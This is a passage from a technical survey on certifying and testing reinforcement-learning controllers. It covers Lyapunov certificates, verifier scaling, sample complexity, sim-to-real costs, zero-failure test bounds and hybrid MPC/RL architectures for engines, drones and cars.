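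Feedback makes the problem worse, because a poor control input in an unfamiliar state can move the plant into even less familiar states. Training on many varied simulations widens the range of familiar states and often works well. But Schoellig and colleagues point out that designers find it hard to predict how much performance they will give up for this robustness. The wider range still has limits, and engineers need some way to establish them.

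### Proving that a particular policy is stable

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues made a well-known early attempt at this check in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). They modelled the unknown part of the plant with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error band to each prediction. They checked on a grid of states whether a given Lyapunov function would fall even at the worst edge of the band, and they added a margin to cover the gaps between grid points. The agent explored only inside the region that passed. The data it collected there narrowed the error band, which let the region grow.

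The agent improved a neural network policy for a simulated inverted pendulum without letting it fall. It needed a stabilising policy to start from, known bounds on how sharply the dynamics can change, and error bands that hold with high probability. The grid also limits how many state variables the plant can have. With 100 points per variable, a pendulum with two variables needs 10,000 points, and a plant with six needs a trillion.

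Goodall and Belardinelli also use Gaussian processes, but they do not prove that the policy is stable. At each step they predict whether a backup controller could still return the plant to an invariant set, and they hand control to the backup if the prediction is uncertain. They assume that the backup controller and its invariant set are available. The permitted chance of failure must also be divided among all the steps. At 36,000 steps an hour, the engine requirement from the previous section, $1.25\times10^{-7}$ excesses an hour, allows about $3.5\times10^{-12}$ per step. I doubt anyone could confirm from data that a Gaussian process is reliable that far into its tails.

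Most later work represents the Lyapunov function as a second neural network. A learning program trains this network to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions at sampled states. Because this does not prove that the conditions hold at other states, a verifier searches the whole region for a state where they fail. Each counterexample joins the training data, and the cycle repeats until the verifier proves that none remain.

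Some methods train the policy in the same cycle. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) do this in continuous time in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, and *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) does it in discrete time. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) instead start with a finished policy in *Hyperlyve*, which is more useful to an engineer who already has one from RL.

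A barrier certificate proves that the plant stays within its limits, without proving that it settles. It is a function $b$ that is non-negative on a set of permitted states and satisfies

$$b(x_{k+1}) - b(x_k) \ge -\alpha\big(b(x_k)\big), \qquad 0 \le \alpha(r) \le r .$$

In one step, $b$ can fall by at most its current value, so it never becomes negative. For the car on moderate hills, $b(x) = 2-|x|$ works because its next value is always at least 95% of its current one. A Lyapunov function $V$ can serve the same purpose, because if $V$ falls everywhere in the set where $V \le c$, the state cannot leave that set. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) uses this fact to certify a region from which the plant settles.

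### How a verifier covers every state

To prove stability, a verifier has to follow the network's outputs through the equations of the plant as well.

Bound propagation takes a box of states and computes upper and lower bounds on every quantity computed from them. For the car with its simple policy, $u=-0.5\,x$, its Lyapunov function, $V = x^2$, and errors between 1 and 2 m/s, the policy's output lies between −1 and −0.5 m/s², so the next error is at most $2 - 0.05 = 1.95$ m/s. According to these bounds, $V$ could be as low as 1 before the step and as high as 3.8 after it, so they don't prove that $V$ decreases, although it falls by 9.75% at every point in the box. The bounds are loose because they combine the largest error with the weakest braking, which never occur together.

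The verifier then splits the box and tries again, a procedure called branch and bound. Here a box passes once its width is less than 5% of the value at its lower end, so 15 boxes are enough to cover the range. Boxes near the target would have to become infinitely small, so verifiers usually leave out a small neighbourhood around it.

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 15 boxes per variable, a plant with six variables needs 11 million boxes, and one with twelve needs 130 trillion. Good verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use sloping bounds, which are much tighter than the constant ones above, but the amount of computation still rises steeply. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports this problem even after moving the computation to graphics processors.

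Reachability analysis follows a box of starting states forward in time and checks whether it ever touches a forbidden state. Any looseness in the bounds accumulates with each step. With the simple bounds above, the car's box grows by 5% a step while the true set of errors shrinks by 5%, so after 100 steps the computed box is 130 times wider than at the start. Better methods track how the variables depend on one another. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids the accumulation by working backwards from the forbidden states on a grid. It finds nearly the largest possible safe set, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

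Yarbrough and colleagues split the region more cleverly, using the pieces on which their Lyapunov network $V$ is linear. They find all the pieces and check each one separately. They need to check only the corners of a piece to show that $V$ is positive throughout it. Because $V$ has a constant slope on each piece, they need bounds only for the plant and its policy to show that $V$ falls.

This helped a great deal on a simulated two-joint robot arm, which has four state variables and a policy with four layers of 64 units. Their final check took 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier, Vibecheck, had not finished the same check after an hour. The total time, including finding the Lyapunov function, was 53 minutes. They also proved that checking such a function is co-NP-complete, so no method can be fast on every instance unless P = NP.

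### How large a plant these methods can handle

Li and colleagues proved convergence for plants with two state variables and for a cart balancing a pole, which has four. The cart took 21 hours to verify. For a drone that moves in a vertical plane, which has six variables, 58 hours of computation proved only that the state never leaves a certain set, not that it converges.

There was no formal proof of stability for a full drone with twelve variables. More than a million simulated flights all reached the target, but a longer search often still found states where the Lyapunov condition failed. The policy may well have been stable anyway, because such a failure shows only that this particular Lyapunov function does not prove stability.

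Other recent papers differ in the size of system they handle and the properties they prove. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* handles a drone with six state variables in bounded wind. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) handles a drone with ten state variables and proves that nearby trajectories converge, a property called contraction. The proof holds only inside a certain region, which some trajectories leave. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) covers systems with random disturbances, but its strict guarantees are limited to systems with at most five variables.

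| Work | Plant | State variables | Result | Required knowledge of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) | Simulated pendulum | 2 | Stable region, with high probability | Initial stabilising policy, smoothness bounds, valid error bands |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Cart and pole | 4 | Convergence to a small neighbourhood of the target | Exact equations |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | State stays in a set | Exact equations |
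| Li and colleagues (2025) | Full drone | 12 | Simulated flights only, no proof | Exact equations |
| Yarbrough and colleagues (2026) | Two-joint robot arm | 4 | Stability in a fixed region | Exact equations |
| *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) | Drone in wind | 6 | Stability despite disturbances | Equations and a bound on the wind |
| *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers* (2026) | Drone | 10 | Contraction in a region | Equations |
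| *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) | Plants with random disturbances | Up to 5 | Strict guarantees on probabilities | Equations and a model of the randomness |

Yarbrough and colleagues also handled ten variables, in 77 seconds, but in an epidemic model with no controller. Their method can list the 6.4 million linear pieces of an aerospace RL policy in 16 minutes, though this doesn't prove anything about the aircraft. Large networks are therefore less of an obstacle than they used to be, and the plant (the system being controlled) is harder to analyse than the network.

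*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) gives a higher range, six to twelve state variables, for the systems that exactly verified Lyapunov networks can handle. Part of the difference is probably due to which results are counted. Some of the earlier studies worked in discrete time, which removes some awkward derivatives from the verification, and some replaced the plant's equations with a neural network.

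### Why these proofs have not replaced the safety layer

A completed certificate is strong evidence of stability because it covers every state in its region for all future time. A certified policy also runs in a fixed time, unlike many MPC solvers. I expect direct certification to be practical for a small control loop with two to four state variables and well-known physics, such as a motor that positions a valve.

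The larger loops are harder to check because they have more state variables. Even a fairly simple model of a turbocharged diesel engine's air supply has about eight. Delays add more, because the controller's recent inputs become part of the state. With steps of 0.1 s, the 0.2 s delay in Lin and colleagues' car simulation would add two variables to the original three.

The need for equations is even more awkward. Designers turn to RL largely because nobody has modelled the machine well, yet nearly all the proofs above start from a known model. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), for example, includes a benchmark for proving the stability of a drone in a vertical plane, but the benchmark describes the drone by a small network trained to approximate its motion. A proof for that network applies to the drone only if it also includes a bound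 on the approximation error.

*Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) infers stability from a finite number of recorded trajectories, without a model. The conclusion holds only with a certain probability, so the method is closer to statistical testing than to the proofs above. It also depends on the recorded trajectories representing the conditions in service.

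*React to Surprises* (2025) restricts the agent to policies that are stable by design, whatever the reward or training data, so the finished policy does not need to be checked for stability. But the designer needs a suitable stabilised loop to build on, and the guarantee again depends on assumptions about the plant.

An MPC safety layer also depends on a model and is subject to mismatch, but it solves an easier problem. A certificate for the policy must cover every state in the region in advance, while a predictive safety filter only has to find one safe continuation from the plant's current state. The designer still has to prove that the plan ends in an invariant set, but that set can be small and the controller inside it can be simple, and Lyapunov methods handle such problems well.

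The filter's guarantee also does not depend on how the policy behaves. Engineers can therefore retrain the policy without redoing the safety layer's proof, whereas a directly certified policy needs a new certificate whenever its weights change.

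## Estimating the data needed to train a controller and to show that it is safe

A developer needs data to train the agent to find a good policy and to show that the finished controller rarely fails, and an ample amount for one purpose can be far too little for the other. Training data can come from a simulator, from many successive versions of the policy and from deliberately unusual inputs. Failures are useful in training because the agent learns from them. Test data must come from the finished controller, in conditions like those of service. The amount of test data needed depends on the failure rate that the requirement permits, however simple the plant is.

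Showing by testing alone that a controller is safe can take far more data than training it. One engine controller described below took 72 hours to train, but it would take 24 million hours of testing to show that a controller meets the generator engine's limit of $1.25\times10^{-7}$ pressure excesses an hour.

### How much data learning needs in theory

The clearest theoretical results concern the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the problem of controlling a linear plant at the lowest quadratic cost. The tanker in the previous section was an example with one state variable. In general there are $n$ state variables and $d$ inputs,

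$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k,$$

and the learner does not know the matrices $A$ and $B$.

*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) compares two ways of learning a controller from $N$ runs of $T$ steps each. The model-based method applies random inputs, fits $A$ and $B$ by least squares, and computes the best controller as if the fitted model were exact. The model-free method, a policy gradient, adds noise to the inputs and shifts the controller towards the noise that preceded low costs, without estimating $A$ or $B$. To ensure that the policy gradient would converge, Tu and Recht chose easy plants, which are stable without control and whose inputs can cancel the effect of the current state in one step without adding to the cost.

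| Method | Extra cost after $N$ runs, leaving out constants | Relative to model-based, for $n=8$, $d=2$, $T=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | At most $nd/N$ | 1 |
| Policy gradient, basic | At least $T^2dn^3/N$ | 640,000 |
| Policy gradient, given the true value of each state | At least $Tdn^2/N$ | 800 |
| Policy gradient, given the true advantage of each input | At least $d^2n/N$ | 2 |

The last column shows only how the gap scales, because it omits constants that could change the gap considerably. Model-free learning comes close to the model-based method only in the last row, where the agent receives an exact advantage function, which gives how much better an input is than the policy's usual choice. Nobody could compute this function without knowing the plant. Tu and Recht also proved that no method of this general kind can beat the $nd/N$ scaling on these plants.

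Their results describe what happens as $N$ becomes very large, but a developer also wants to know how much data it takes before the controller is stable at all. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) calls this initial amount the burn-in. With less data than this, a controller that treats the fitted model as exact may destabilise the plant. A robust controller, designed for every plant consistent with the data, is safer at that stage but has a weaker performance guarantee. After the burn-in, the error in the fitted model shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ and the extra cost in proportion to the square of that error, so ten times the data reduces the extra cost to a tenth.

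The burn-in is short for a very simple plant. The car from the background section follows $x_{k+1} = 0.95\,x_k + 0.1\,w_k$ under its one-line policy. If the disturbance varies randomly from step to step, the standard error in estimating the 0.95 coefficient is about $\sqrt{(1-0.95^2)/N}$, where $N$ now counts steps. This error is 0.03 after ten seconds of driving and 0.003 after 17 minutes.

Other plants are much harder. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) proved in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* that the number of samples needed to find a stabilising controller can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, whatever the algorithm. This happens in some underactuated plants, which have fewer inputs than state variables. They illustrate the difficulty with a plant that has two state variables, $y$ and $z$:

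$$y_{k+1} = y_k + \alpha z_k + w_k, \qquad z_{k+1} = u_k + v_k .$$

The input can influence $y$ only through $z$, so a controller with the wrong sign for $\alpha$ would push $y$ away from the target. If the inputs and the disturbances $w$ and $v$ all have a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 20,000 samples to determine the sign of $\alpha$ with reasonable confidence when $\alpha = 0.01$, and 2 million when $\alpha = 0.001$. In a longer chain of variables, the influence of the input can shrink at every link. An engineer who knows from physics which way a valve moves the pressure does not need those samples, which is a good reason to give the learner whatever model exists.

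An accurate model is not always enough to stabilise a plant. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) describes plants that are easy to identify but still need exponentially many samples to stabilise. These are worst cases. Tsiamis and colleagues show that the number of samples grows at most exponentially with the number of steps an input needs to reach every state variable, provided that no coupling between the variables along the way is too weak. Plants that need only a few steps therefore remain manageable.

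### Training times in simulation and on hardware

No comparable formulas exist for deep RL on nonlinear plants, so developers rely on experience. Elnagdi (2026) writes in *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms need millions or billions of steps for complex tasks.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) converts such counts into time on a machine. Its training budget for a simulated four-legged robot was 8 million steps, which took about five hours on four processor cores and would have taken a real robot 111 hours. The researchers had first trained a separate policy for recovering from trouble, during which the simulated robot fell 17,723 times. Nobody could let a real robot, let alone a ship's engine, fail that often in training.

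Training on real hardware is possible but can be slow. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that 10 million steps took about 19 days on a platform with a real camera and real actuators. *SafeExplorer*, however, cites a result by Smith and colleagues, who needed only about 20 minutes of real-world training. The amount of training needed therefore depends heavily on the task and the algorithm, and a developer should be wary of applying one plant's figure to another.

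Simulation can make training practical even when it runs slower than the real system. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) describes a controller for a tokamak, a fusion device that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. Training took about a million steps of one millisecond, or 17 minutes of plasma time, and ran in 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor. It consisted of about 10,000 episodes of a tenth of a second each, which would have been impractical to run on the machine.

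A simulator can also reduce the amount of real data needed. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a robot learned to open a drawer from 20 real demonstrations plus RL in simulation, and it succeeded more often than one trained on 200 real demonstrations alone. The 200 demonstrations took about two working days to collect. Building the simulator, which was shared among four tasks, took one working day, and the computers then ran unattended for about 11 hours.

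### What the gap between simulator and machine costs

A policy trained in simulation adapts to the simulator, including its errors. The real machine has noisier sensors, slower actuators and physics that the simulator leaves out. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, replacing simulated images with real camera images substantially reduced the agent's performance, even with no real actuators involved.

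Picerno, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer of Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers from Model- to Hardware-in-the-Loop*, measured how much training a diesel engine controller needed. Their policy controlled the valve that returns some exhaust gas to the cylinders, which lowers nitrogen oxide emissions but tends to produce more soot. They first trained it entirely in simulation, at 7.5 times real time. Then they moved it to a test rig that connected a production control unit and a real turbocharger, throttle valves and injectors to a simulated engine. The rig could run only in real time.

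Without further training, the policy cut nitrogen oxides by 23% compared with the production controller but raised soot by 30%. More training with the same reward did not restore the balance between the two. Picerno and colleagues had to change the reward's penalty on nitrogen oxides, and made five training runs on the rig to find a good value. With the new reward, the policy that trained fastest needed 40 hours in simulation and 32 on the rig. It produced 6% less soot than the production controller and practically the same nitrogen oxides. A policy trained only on the rig needed 189 hours.

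The 5.9-fold saving in rig time is a best case. Picerno and colleagues transferred four policies from different stages of the simulated training. The fastest needed 32 hours on the rig, and the other three needed 134 to 205. The least trained policy was the slowest and took longer than training from scratch. The 32 hours also exclude the five runs spent on the reward. They trained each policy only once on the rig, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

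The simulation and the rig used the same engine model, so the changes in emissions came only from the control unit and the actuators. A real engine would add further differences. Picerno and colleagues note that their model omits component ageing.

Developers can narrow the gap by calibrating the simulator against measurements or by training on many varied simulations. They can also give the agent less to learn. In *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning*, Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues (2026) let the agent add only small corrections to an existing engine map, so it explores close to settings that already work. But a map that needs large changes may then take several rounds of training.

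An imperfect simulator is often good enough for training, because some further training on hardware can correct the policy's errors. But simulated hours are evidence of safety only to the extent that there is good reason to believe the simulator reproduces the failures that matter.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a controller fails at random at a constant rate of $p$ times an hour. The probability that it runs for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-pT}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$, the test must be long enough that a controller with rate $p$ would get through it at most 5% of the time:

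$$e^{-pT} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 machines running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | About 4 months |
| $1.25\times10^{-7}$ (the generator engine) | 24 million | 27 years |
| $10^{-9}$ (catastrophic failures in aviation) | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

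One failure during the test raises the amount of testing required from $3/p$ to about $4.7/p$, and two raise it to $6.3/p$. A developer who wants a good chance of passing needs a controller whose true failure rate is well below the claimed rate. If the true rate is a third of the claimed rate, the controller has only a 37% chance of completing the $3/p$ test without failure. At a tenth of the claimed rate, the chance is 74%.

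*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, made this argument well known for self-driving cars. It started from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires data on nearly a hundred deaths.

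Could other evidence make up for missing hours? Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined this with Bayesian statistics. For somebody who initially considers all failure rates equally plausible, the chance that a system which has run $t_0$ hours without failure will run another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After a perfect test of 3,000 hours, there is therefore only a 50% chance of another 3,000 hours without failure. Good design practice or experience with similar systems can justify a more optimistic starting point, which acts like extra test hours. But a developer with 30,000 hours of testing and a target of $10^{-9}$ would need prior evidence worth almost 3 billion hours, and the test would contribute a hundred-thousandth of the total. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify such a strong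 belief about complex software.

Another approach is to test two parts separately and multiply the results, which assumes that the parts fail independently. Suppose a learned policy gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and the MPC safety layer fails to correct one in 100,000 of these commands. The combined rate would be $10^{-9}$ an hour, and each part seems testable. But testing cannot confirm that the parts fail independently, because joint failures are too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli (1993) make the corresponding argument about redundant programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

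In a hybrid controller, the learned policy and the safety layer may both misjudge the same wet road or trust the same faulty sensor. If the policy gives one dangerous command every 10,000 hours and the layer misses one in 1,000 of these, the combined failure rate is $10^{-7}$ per hour, a hundred times the claimed rate. To support the claimed rate, the developer would have to test the layer on 300,000 dangerous commands that the policy actually gives. Collecting them would take 3 billion hours, as long as testing the whole controller.

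Very low failure rates may still be attainable, but the evidence for them has to come mainly from sources other than such tests, which authorities do not require for conventional software. For a hybrid controller, the obvious candidate is a proof about the safety layer, with tests used to check the proof's assumptions.

### Why retraining can void earlier tests

The zero-failure bound applies to one unchanging controller. If a developer retrains the policy, the earlier test hours are evidence only about the old version. If a fleet of 100 machines receives a new policy every week, each version runs for at most 16,800 hours, so a week without failure gives an upper bound on the failure rate of only about $1.8\times10^{-4}$ an hour. After ten years without a failure, the fleet would have run for 8.8 million hours, but the bound for the current version would be no lower unless the developer could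 show that the versions are equally safe.

Testing many policies and reporting only a success can overstate the evidence for safety. Suppose a developer trains 20 policies, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit $p$, and tests each for $3/p$ hours. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the developer reports only the successful test, the claimed 95% confidence does not hold. The developer should therefore choose the policy before the final test begins and report every attempt.

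Some evidence remains valid after retraining. Operating hours that demonstrate a pressure sensor's reliability still count if the new policy does not strain the sensor more than the old one did. The developer can also feed recorded measurements to the new policy and look for odd commands. But the recordings reflect the old policy's actions, so they cannot show how the plant would have behaved under the new one.

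### What faster forms of testing can recover

**Accelerated testing** leaves out the hours in which the failure cannot occur. Suppose the generator engine can exceed 200 bar only during a sudden change of load, and that one occurs every ten hours in service. The permitted rate is then $1.25\times10^{-6}$ per load change, and 2.4 million load changes without exceeding 200 bar would be enough. A test bed that changes the load every 30 seconds needs 20,000 hours instead of 24 million, and ten engines running in parallel could finish in three months.

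This greatly reduces the testing needed, but it is valid only if steady running is harmless. A slowly drifting sensor or a gradual build-up of soot might cause an excess only after hundreds of quiet hours, and the accelerated test would miss it. The developer needs a separate argument to rule out such causes.

**Rare-event simulation** makes failures common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a failure occurs whenever a normally distributed disturbance is more than five standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of $2.9\times10^{-7}$ per run. Ordinary simulation needs about 350 million runs to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10%. Importance sampling, a form of rare-event simulation, draws disturbances from a distribution centred on five standard deviations, so that about half the runs fail. It weights each failure by the disturbance's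 true probability density divided by the density used for sampling, which is $e^{12.5-5z}$ for a disturbance of $z$ standard deviations. This gives the same precision with about 570 runs.

The estimate is precise only for the simulated system. If the real disturbance has a standard deviation 10% larger than the simulated one, the true failure probability is almost ten times higher, and more simulation runs will not reveal the mistake. The method also works best when the developer already knows what kind of disturbance causes failures. A neural network may fail under unrelated conditions, for example after a mild disturbance at an unusual temperature. If the sampler rarely tests those conditions, the estimate is too low but appears accurate.

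Splitting needs less of this knowledge. The simulator saves every run that reaches a level closer to the limit, say 180 bar, and restarts many copies from that point. If one run in 100 reaches 180 bar, one in 100 of those copies reaches 190, and one in 100 of the copies restarted there reaches the limit of 200, a few thousand short runs can estimate a probability of one in a million. But splitting still relies on the simulator, and it fails if the plant can jump to the limit without passing through the intermediate levels.

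Scenario-based testing starts from a list of situations, such as another car cutting in or a sensor failing on a hill. The developer estimates how often each situation occurs and how often the controller fails in it, multiplies the two, and adds up the results to estimate the overall failure rate. This method focuses testing on difficult situations, and engineers can repeat each one after every retraining.

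The weak point is the situations that the list omits, and the zero-failure bound also applies to them. If 10,000 hours of recorded driving contain no example of a situation, it may still occur as often as once every 3,300 hours. Even if the list covers 99.9% of operating time, a controller with a target of $10^{-7}$ failures an hour must fail less than once per 10,000 hours spent in the remaining 0.1%, in situations that nobody has identified.

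All three methods are better at finding failures than at showing that none remain. Exceeding a limit once on the test bed proves that the controller breaks its requirement if the same conditions can occur in service, however artificially the test produced them.

Developers can also learn more from each hour of data by recording how close the plant came to its limit. A four-stroke engine at 1,500 revolutions a minute produces 45,000 peak pressures per cylinder every hour, and engineers can fit a curve to the highest of them to estimate how often the peak would pass 200 bar. This extrapolation assumes that the controller behaves at 200 bar much as it does at 190, which is risky for a neural network that has never been exposed to such pressures. Developers can also use the recordings for the less ambitious task of bounding the error of the model in the MPC safety layer.

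## Choosing what the learned part may change

Test hours count only for the parts of a controller that stay the same, so a designer should decide early which parts learning may change. That decision also determines whether the MPC's guarantees still apply to the command that reaches the actuator.

Reiter and colleagues classify hybrids by the job the MPC does in the RL algorithm. It can be an expert that a network learns from, a part of the deployed policy, or a part of the critic. An expert or critic normally works only during training, which leaves the network alone with the plant afterwards. Where the MPC contains learned parts, they distinguish four architectures:

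- Integrated: the network is inside the optimisation problem.
- Hierarchical: the network runs first and passes its output to the MPC.
- Parallel: the network's output corrects the MPC's.
- Parameterised: RL learns a fixed set of numbers that do not depend on the state.

### Where the network sits in the signal path

In a common hierarchical arrangement, the network sets a reference from the measurements, and the MPC computes the inputs. For the car, the network could set a target speed while the MPC operates the throttle and brakes. If the target is 40 m/s, the MPC takes the car only to the 30 m/s limit. If the target keeps switching between 20 and 30 m/s, the car never settles at a steady speed, even though it stays within the limit.

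The limit holds only if the reference cannot make the MPC problem infeasible. Suppose the designer requires every five-second plan to end at the target speed. If the car can gain at most 10 m/s in that time and is travelling at 16 m/s, no valid plan exists when the network sets a target of 28 m/s. Some walking robots reverse the order: an MPC plans the movement and an RL policy tracks it, so the network determines the final command.

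RL can also tune the MPC's weights, model or constraints. It may learn one setting for all conditions, or a network may choose a new setting at every step. The MPC still computes the command, but RL may have changed the limits the MPC enforces.

A network can also supply the terminal cost, the MPC's estimate of costs beyond its horizon. Developers can take this network from an ordinary RL critic or update it while the MPC runs:

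$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta \bar V_\theta(x), \qquad \delta = \ell(x,u) + \bar V_\theta(x') - \bar V_\theta(x).$$

Reiter and colleagues note that this update does not in general converge to the optimal cost, and that nobody has established what it converges to. The MPC minimises predicted cost, so it tends to steer towards states whose cost the network underestimates. Separate constraints and a fixed terminal set still keep the plan within its limits, but stability is no longer assured. The network can also make the optimisation problem nonconvex and slow to solve.

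In a predictive safety filter, the policy sends its proposed action to the MPC, which sends a command to the actuator. The MPC applies the action unchanged if it can find a safe continuation, and otherwise changes it.

The order is different when a network adds a correction to a conventional controller's output. Even if that controller is an MPC, its constraints apply to its own command and not to the sum. A hard bound on the correction can restore the guarantee. With the car's one-line policy, a correction $r_k$ gives

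$$x_{k+1} = 0.95\,x_k + 0.1\,(w_k + r_k).$$

If hills and wind contribute at most 0.5 m/s² and the correction is also at most 0.5 m/s², the errors between −2 and 2 m/s remain an invariant set, since $0.95 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (0.5+0.5) = 2$. The designer can therefore treat any correction the network makes within this limit as one more disturbance.

Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, blend the two commands instead. Their algorithm, RL-AR, applies

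$$u = \beta(x)\,u_{\text{MPC}} + (1-\beta(x))\,u_{\text{RL}},$$

where the weight $\beta$ starts close to 1 everywhere and then changes to increase the critic's estimate of the return. They prove that if the RL policy becomes optimal in some state, the best weight there is zero. The MPC therefore loses its influence as learning succeeds. RL-AR kept its simulated plants safe during training even when the MPC's model parameters were more than 60% off, and its tests included blood glucose control and a chemical reactor. But the accompanying theorem bounds the difference in return between the blend and the MPC, not the violation of any limit. A blend can even be worse than both of its parts. If the MPC steers left around an obstacle and the policy steers right, the average may go straight into it.

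Finally, a network can imitate the MPC and replace it, usually because the solver is too slow. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) start with a robust MPC that tolerates a bounded error in its control input. They train a network to copy it, then use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average can be from the true one, to check that the copying error stays within the tolerance.

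This gives a statistical guarantee whose strength depends on the number of samples. If all $N$ independent samples pass, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the failure probability below $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence once $N \ge \ln 20/(2\varepsilon^2)$. A 1% bound therefore takes 15,000 samples, and a 0.1% bound takes 1.5 million. The zero-failure calculation in the previous section needs only about 300 and 3,000, though Hoeffding's inequality also covers tests with some failures. Reiter and colleagues describe a stricter alternative, which computes the worst copying error by solving a mixed-integer optimisation problem.

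| Arrangement | Last word on the actuator | What survives any network output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network sets the MPC's reference | MPC | Constraints and recursive feasibility, if neither depends on the reference | Plant never settles, or pursues a bad target within its limits |
| RL tunes only the MPC's cost | MPC | Constraints and recursive feasibility, if the MPC secures them separately from the cost | Sluggish or unstable control within the limits |
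| RL tunes the model or constraints | MPC | Nothing, unless the design restricts the updates | MPC enforces the wrong limits |
| Network supplies the terminal cost | MPC | Constraints, with a fixed terminal set and a solver that finishes in time | Poor plans, late solutions |
| MPC filters the network's action | MPC | Constraints and recursive feasibility | Repeated overrides, excessive caution |
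| Network corrects a controller's output | The sum of both | Nothing, unless the correction has a hard bound that the design allows for | Correction cancels a safe command |
| Learned weight blends MPC and RL | The blend | Nothing once the MPC's weight can fall | MPC loses influence where the critic is wrong |
| Network imitates the MPC | Network | Nothing; a check of the finished network can give a statistical guarantee | Large copying error in a rare state |

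The guarantees in the third column also require the model error to stay within the bounds that the MPC was designed for.

### Tuning an MPC whose model is wrong

An engineer with a poor model would normally try to fit a better one. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an MPC can produce the optimal policy even with a wrong model, provided its costs compensate for the error. Let $V^\star(x)$ be the lowest achievable cost on the real plant from state $x$, and $Q^\star(x,u)$ the lowest cost if the first input is $u$. For a deterministic model $\hat f$, the compensating stage cost is

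$$\hat\ell(x,u) = Q^\star(x,u) - \gamma V^\star\big(\hat f(x,u)\big),$$

with $V^\star$ as the terminal cost. When the MPC adds these costs along a plan, most of the $V^\star$ terms cancel. What remains is $Q^\star$ for the first input plus a penalty for each later departure from the optimal policy, so the optimal policy gives the lowest total.

Take a plant that follows $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k$, with a cost of $x^2 + 2u^2$ per step and no discounting. The optimal policy is $u = -0.5x$, and the total cost is $2x^2$. Suppose the model wrongly predicts $1.2x+u$. With the original stage cost and an infinite horizon, the MPC would use a gain of 0.68 and pay 7% more than necessary. The compensating stage cost is $0.12x^2 - 0.8xu + 2u^2$. Even a one-step plan then minimises

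$$0.12x^2 - 0.8xu + 2u^2 + 2(1.2x+u)^2,$$

which has its minimum at $u=-0.5x$, exactly the optimal policy.

The model may be wrong only up to a point. Gros and Zanon consider the same plant with a model that predicts $2x+u$. Under the optimal policy, this model predicts an error that grows by 50% a step, so the method works only with the exact terminal cost. The only solution that is stable in the model has a gain of 4/3 instead of the optimal 0.5.

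Nobody can calculate $Q^\star$ for a plant that nobody has modelled well. Gros and Zanon therefore give the MPC adjustable parameters $\theta$ in its costs, model and constraints, and let RL tune them from the measured costs. After each step, the algorithm solves the MPC problem with the first input fixed at the applied $u$, which gives $Q_\theta(x,u)$. It also solves the ordinary problem from the next state $x'$, which gives $V_\theta(x')$. The Q-learning update is

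$$\delta = \ell(x,u) + \gamma V_\theta(x') - Q_\theta(x,u), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(x,u).$$

The gradient is surprisingly cheap. The solver already works with the Lagrangian $\mathcal L_\theta$, which is the cost plus each constraint times a multiplier. At the optimum, a small change in the plan does not affect the Lagrangian to first order, so the algorithm can hold the solution $y^\star$ fixed and differentiate only the places where $\theta$ appears explicitly:

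$$\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(x,u) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal L_\theta(x,y^\star).$$

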